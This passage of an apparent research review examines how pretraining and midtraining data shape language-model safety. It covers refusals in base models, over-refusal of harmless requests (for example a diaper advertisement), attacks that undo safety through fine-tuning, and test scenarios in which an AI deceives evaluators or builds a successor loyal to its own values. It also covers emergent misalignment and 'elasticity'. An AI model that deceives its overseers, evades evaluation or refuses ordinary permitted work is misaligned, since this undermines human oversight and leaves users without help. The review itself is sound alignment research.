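|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Pretraining and post-training | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining gave protection here only when post-training also included them. The base model had benefited from them, so ordinary SFT must have removed most of that benefit, at least against these attacks. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference in format between the pretraining and SFT data. Adding reflections to post-training produced most of the improvement, but also including them in pretraining cut the remaining rate by more than half.

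Pretraining seems to have helped by showing the model a wider range of unsafe text. The model that saw reflections in both stages recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the one that saw them only in post-training. Models that saw reflections only in post-training improved quickly with size, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but never matched those that saw them in both stages. A scarcity of reflections in pretraining may therefore matter less for larger models, which can learn more from a small set of post-training examples.

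The reflections' durability also depended on two safeguards. A company that controlled the fine-tuning could mix a few of its own examples into the customer's data and prompt the model to begin each response with a reflection. With both safeguards, attack success was 0% after benign fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 20.8% and 79.5% without them. With the safeguards, reflections learned only in post-training also survived benign fine-tuning, so the extra durability from pretraining showed only when the fine-tuning data was harmful.

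### Refusing harmless requests

Adding refusals can also make a model refuse too much. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM declined to write an advertisement for diapers and a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, the latter on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. On ordinary requests, it gave a helpful response 88.7% of the time, compared with 93.7% for their ordinary model and 96.0% for the one with safety reflections. On a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the ordinary model 27.4%.

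Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found that safety pretraining didn't make refusals more common. Yet in the same paper's introduction, they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

SafeLM may refuse too often because every request in RefuseWeb meets with a refusal, while the web pages in the rest of the corpus probably contain few dialogues in which someone asks for help and gets it. A model could learn from this that requests in general lead to refusals. But SafeLM and Li and colleagues' models also had different post-training, so comparing them can't show that pretraining caused the excess refusals.

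Fine-tuning can have this effect, as it did in the abstention experiments, but the wording of the examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on statements of refusal, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. With anywhere from 256 to 2,048 safety examples, the models trained only on reasons wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests. Perhaps this is because a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" is easy to attach to any request, while a reason has to fit the specific request. If the same holds in pretraining, articles like those in the Moral Education data might be less likely than dialogues to cause excessive refusal.

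### Refusals by base models

Base models refuse some harmful requests even when nobody has deliberately added refusals to their corpus. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. They counted responses that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat models.

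In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. The researchers took the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this difference to the base models' activations made them refuse most harmful requests, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals. The difference worked whether it came from the base model or the chat version.

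Transcripts of chatbot conversations are one possible source of these refusals. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted many of its responses online, and web crawls could have collected them. A base model trained on later text may therefore have learned to refuse from a post-trained chatbot's responses. Developers also change the corpus. Readers of the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus, and that Alibaba had included synthetic text and instruction data in the corpus for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the test.

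The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned almost entirely from text that predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. When the researchers strengthened these refusals by altering the model's activations, it often responded that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the difference in activations didn't stop this model from refusing, so its refusal mechanism may be different.

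A comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, a 2020 corpus, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labeled the speakers only as user and assistant. When the prompt also described a polite and helpful AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming to be incapable. Another reader suggested that a base model would predict more scrupulous behavior from an "assistant" than from a "henchman". People in ordinary text turn down requests that are improper or beyond their abilities, and the right description of the speaker may be enough to make a model do the same.

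So chatbot transcripts can't be the only source of refusals, although they may explain why newer base models refuse in a chatbot's style. The 13% and 48% figures are rough, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter what a base model writes. But even 13% would give reinforcement learning plenty of refusals to strengthen.

### Training on responses alone

If pretraining has already taught a model which requests are harmful, fine-tuning should only need to supply the refusals. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* with *response tuning*, which trains a base model on responses without the requests that prompted them. They added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, without showing the model which requests were refused.

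The table shows results for one set of ordinary responses. The last column covers harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, no refusals in training | With 500 refusals | With 500 refusals and their requests | Harmless requests refused, with 500 refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 91% | 24% |
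| Mistral-7B | 21% | 49% | 89% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% | 14% |

A third of the training responses were refusals, so a model whose refusals didn't depend on the request would refuse about a third of both harmful and harmless requests. But all four models refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, so they must have learned to connect refusals with harmful requests largely in pretraining. The training used a form of LoRA, and the result fits the earlier evidence that LoRA can strengthen an existing tendency.

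The refusals did contain some clues about the requests they answered. One, for example, mentions instructions for committing a crime. The method also worked unevenly. With a different set of ordinary responses, 500 refusals barely raised Gemma-2-2B's rate, from 24% to 25%. All but the largest of the four models did much better when training also included the requests, so pretraining hadn't taught them everything they needed.

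These models could also have learned from chatbot transcripts in their unreleased training corpora. An and colleagues repeated their main experiment on OLMo-7B, whose public training data reportedly contains no text in their chat format, and they see the result as supporting their conclusion. That rules out the format as the source, but an ordinary web page could include a chatbot's refusal without using that format. A stricter test of whether scarcity weakens refusal would start with text from before ChatGPT and add the same refusals either in pretraining or in post-training.

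## Documents about well-behaved AI in pretraining data

When a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what an AI assistant would do. Its corpus contains novels in which computers turn on their makers and research papers that warn of AI systems deceiving their developers. Stories in which an AI calmly accepts being switched off are presumably much rarer. A model that learned its expectations of AI from such text might behave accordingly, which researchers call *self-fulfilling misalignment*. (Misaligned behavior is behavior that conflicts with what people intend an AI to do.)

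*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by changing how the corpus portrays AI. Its documents mostly describe what AI systems did and why, whereas the RefuseWeb dialogues show an assistant declining a request. The researchers didn't measure how often ordinary text portrays AI behaving well. They found few such portrayals among 529 documents labeled to check a filter, but most of those documents came from science fiction and writing on AI safety.

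### Four models and their test

The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format. The default model trained on ordinary text. For the second model, a keyword filter for text about AI removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and other documents from the corpus replaced them. The remaining two models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

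The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. In one, the model has to design its successor. It can either give the successor the developers' goals, even though the model's own preferences may be lost, or make the successor loyal to the model's values while making it look to evaluators as if it meets the official specification. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

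For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar situation. They wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind per question on average, including research papers, news articles and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

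| Pretraining and midtraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |
| AI text filtered out, good behavior added | 4% | 4% |

These models had no post-training, so neither rival explanation applies. The drop from 40% to 6% also shows that the model hadn't just memorized the right choice for each situation in its documents. Adding documents about AI misbehavior, by contrast, had no effect on the questions without matching documents.

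Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% is weaker evidence than it seems that ordinary text makes models misbehave. The default model also favored options for their position more strongly than the other models did. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% when averaged over both orders, so this tendency pulls the default model's figure towards 50%, whatever the model has learned about AI. The 9% can't come from guessing or from a preference for one position.

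### Why adding examples beat removing them

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on the questions with matching documents, and adding documents that show good behavior lowered it by 36. Filtering probably helped less because it removed the situations along with the bad responses, as happened when Maini and colleagues trained on only the safest pages. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about an AI with a chance to deceive its evaluators, so the model had to generalize from text about people and other subjects. The added documents include both the situation and a good response. In many of them, the AI considers the harmful option and explains why it chooses the good one.

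A few billion tokens about AI systems facing such choices make up only 1% of the corpus, but their conditional frequency can outweigh that of everything else in it about those choices.

The comparison favors adding examples, however, because the researchers designed the documents, but not the filter, around the test's scenarios. They also tried less targeted additions during midtraining. One set consisted of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. Another contained stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both worked much less well than the targeted documents, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason. Stories also use many tokens for plot and scenery, and small models may struggle to apply a lesson from everyday life to a high-stakes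 choice.

### What remained after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million SFT conversations followed by preference optimization. The researchers also made versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. These versions were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many as the models that received them throughout. The table shows misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The last column shows results with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

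| Documents added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Good behavior, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good behavior, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good behavior, at the end only | 1% | 9% |
| Misbehavior, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misbehavior, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misbehavior, at the end only | 74% | 43% |

The advantage of good examples lasted, and much of it could be gained by adding the documents only in midtraining. With the system prompt, this reduced misaligned choices by about four-fifths as much as adding the documents throughout. Without the system prompt, it gave about half the reduction (24% misaligned choices, compared with 13% for documents throughout and 35% for none). A developer could therefore train an existing base model on such documents without repeating pretraining. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests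 of general ability by two to four percentage points.

Surprisingly, the model that read about misbehavior throughout training ended up better than the default model, at 21% compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early makes it easier to target in post-training. Another possible reason is that each document explained why the AI rejected the aligned option, so the model also learned what that option was. Post-training may then have needed only to reverse the choice.

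Neither explanation accounts for the models that were trained on the same kind of document late and stayed worse than the default. The researchers also cannot clearly explain why the misbehavior model's rate had fallen sharply early in midtraining, when its training data still included as many documents about misbehavior as before. Chance could be involved, since they trained each model only once and reports of failure varied widely between nearly identical training runs.

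### How much the test can show

Tice and colleagues had their models choose between two written options because the models were too weak for realistic tests of AI agents. Such a choice is much easier than acting well over a long task, where nobody lists the options and the harmful one may not look harmful. The result therefore concerns what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what a capable agent does.

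The post-training was also modest. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, not with AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. A developer who targeted those behaviors in post-training might get the same benefit without the documents. OLMo-2 7B, which the researchers tested for comparison, chose the misaligned option only 8% of the time with the same system prompt. A model can therefore do well on this test without the researchers' documents, although OLMo-2's training differed in too many ways to tell which stage was responsible.

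The documents also did not protect against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Every model became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on the good examples.

### Documents and question-and-answer pairs

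Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared documents that teach concern for animals with ordinary fine-tuning examples that teach the same value. Tice and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs. The documents resembled institutional reports and presented concern for animals as something that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop, without ever telling the model to care about animals. In the question-and-answer pairs, a user asked about an animal and an assistant gave a compassionate answer.

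The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming and urban planning, and another model graded the answers. The researchers then trained both models further on instruction data unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated training examples | Score after documents | Score after question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In the first row, the document model learned from about 5.12 million relevant tokens and the model trained on pairs learned from 0.19 million, so the comparison doesn't show that documents teach values better. The answers in the pairs also averaged only 74 tokens. The grading rewards responses that cite evidence and discuss trade-offs, so a model that has learned to answer briefly may score badly for reasons unrelated to compassion. This could explain why the score of the model trained on pairs rose by 11 points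 during training that didn't mention animals.

The later rows give clearer reason for caution, because the documents' advantage had disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. In Tice's experiment, the advantage lasted through more than two million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they added documents to a model that had already been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues added them to base models. Quantity may also explain the difference, since even Tice's late additions contained about 100 times as many tokens as the animal documents.

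### Descriptions against a few demonstrations

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the effects of training on such documents withstand contrary examples. In its invented setting, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a written charter that favors crews that have had less work or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest.

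When the two rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments (2%) replaced by ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other 98% of the examples fit either rule, so those 164 were the only demonstrations that favored one rule, and they had more effect than the 190 million tokens. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

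The documents appeared to help more in a further test, where the fine-tuning examples clearly demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% of the time with them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. Much of what a model learns from documents about conduct may therefore come from the demonstrations in them. Tice's documents contained many demonstrations, since each document showed an AI facing a specific choice.

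In May 2026, Anthropic reported that documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories of AI systems behaving admirably, improved Claude's conduct in tests very unlike the training text. Such stories did not work in Tice's much smaller models. Anthropic also found that demonstrations alone were often not enough. In a related experiment, it trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about intended behavior before fine-tuning them on examples of that behavior. These models took fewer harmful actions as agents than models that received only the fine-tuning, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

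In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up Tice's work directly. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that the effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, and it found no clear improvement on more realistic tests of chat and agents.

### Elasticity

One explanation for why later training is fragile is that models tend to drift back towards their pretraining behavior. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) calls this *elasticity* and derives it from data compression. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because an efficient code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for something with probability *p*. A word the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training a model to predict text therefore amounts to training it to encode that text in as few bits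 as possible.

A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Suppose that it has to compress a large pretraining corpus *D*₁, a small alignment dataset *D*₂ and a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data *D*₃. Under certain assumptions about how the data is distributed, Ji and colleagues prove that as *D*₃ grows, the model's compression of the two older datasets changes at rates related by

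change for *D*₂ ≈ *k* × change for *D*₁, where *k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

up to a constant factor. Tice's models had about 550 billion tokens of pretraining and midtraining and about 4 billion of SFT, so *k* would be nearly 140. A little extra training should then damage what the model learned in SFT far more than what it learned before. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and a spring 140 times as stiff stretches 1/140 as far.

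The proof assumes the model compresses all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and recent text can have more influence than its size suggests. In Tice's base models, 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of training had a larger effect than 5.5 billion spread throughout. So the relative size of the datasets can't alone determine which behavior prevails.

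Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, *resistance*, is that moving a model back towards its earlier behavior is easier than moving it forward. They saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Moving backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later copies had also received more fine-tuning, which might make them better at fitting any answers of this kind.

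The second prediction, *rebound*, is that a model trained further from its original behavior returns faster. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. A parallel test used positive and negative film reviews. Models first trained on more safe responses or positive reviews started out better but fell faster and ended up worse. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round of training directly taught the opposite behavior, so the fall alone doesn't show that the models were returning to what they had learned in pretraining.

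### Later tests of elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that rebound also works in the other direction. Models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data. This fits a pull towards pretraining, but their own theory explains it without one. In its simplest form, for a single token, the rebound is

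−*a* × Σ *p*ᵢ² + (1 − *a*) × Σ *q*ᵢ²

where *a* is the probability that the model goes on to give an aligned response. The *p*ᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in aligned responses, and the *q*ᵢ are the same for misaligned ones. A negative value means a push away from alignment. Suppose that *a* is 90% and misaligned responses have ten equally likely openings, so Σ *q*ᵢ² is 0.1. If every aligned response opens with the same word, Σ *p*ᵢ² is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If aligned responses also have ten equally likely openings, it is only −0.08.

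In the formula, the rebound depends on the model's current behavior and is strongest when that behavior is uniform; the formula has no term for the pretraining corpus. Consistent with this, models trained to be safe with a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained with varied responses, even when the later training was harmless and unrelated to safety. Fine-tuning on stock refusals may therefore be fragile because the refusals are all alike, as well as because they are few compared with the pretraining text.

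Huang and colleagues also found that the earlier training still affected models after it was reversed. They trained models towards a behavior, then reversed it until the models scored about the same as they had at the start. When they taught the behavior again, models that had originally trained on it for longer relearned it faster. A tendency to return to pretrained behavior can't explain that difference, because all the models had already returned to about the same score.

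Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, give more direct evidence of drift towards pretraining. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen to have either the largest effect on the weights or a moderate one. Training on the largest-effect examples moved the models' output closer to that of their base versions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time before this training, 5.8% after training on the moderate examples and 18.4% after training on the largest-effect ones. The largest-effect examples were mostly questions with very short answers, whereas the models usually give long ones, so the drift may have come partly from this mismatch in format. The evidence that these examples pushed the weights back along the path from pretraining was also modest.

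Tice and colleagues tested their own models for elasticity and didn't find it. They continued training the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and all the models stayed close to their post-training rates. If the models were elastic, the default model should have moved back towards the 45% of its base version.

In the safety pretraining experiment, by contrast, training Maini and colleagues' ordinary model on harmless math brought its attack success rate most of the way back to that of its base version. Huang's theory suggests a possible reason for the difference. SFT had made Maini's model refuse nearly every harmful request, an extreme and perhaps uniform behavior, whereas post-training had moved Tice's default model only about ten points from where it started.
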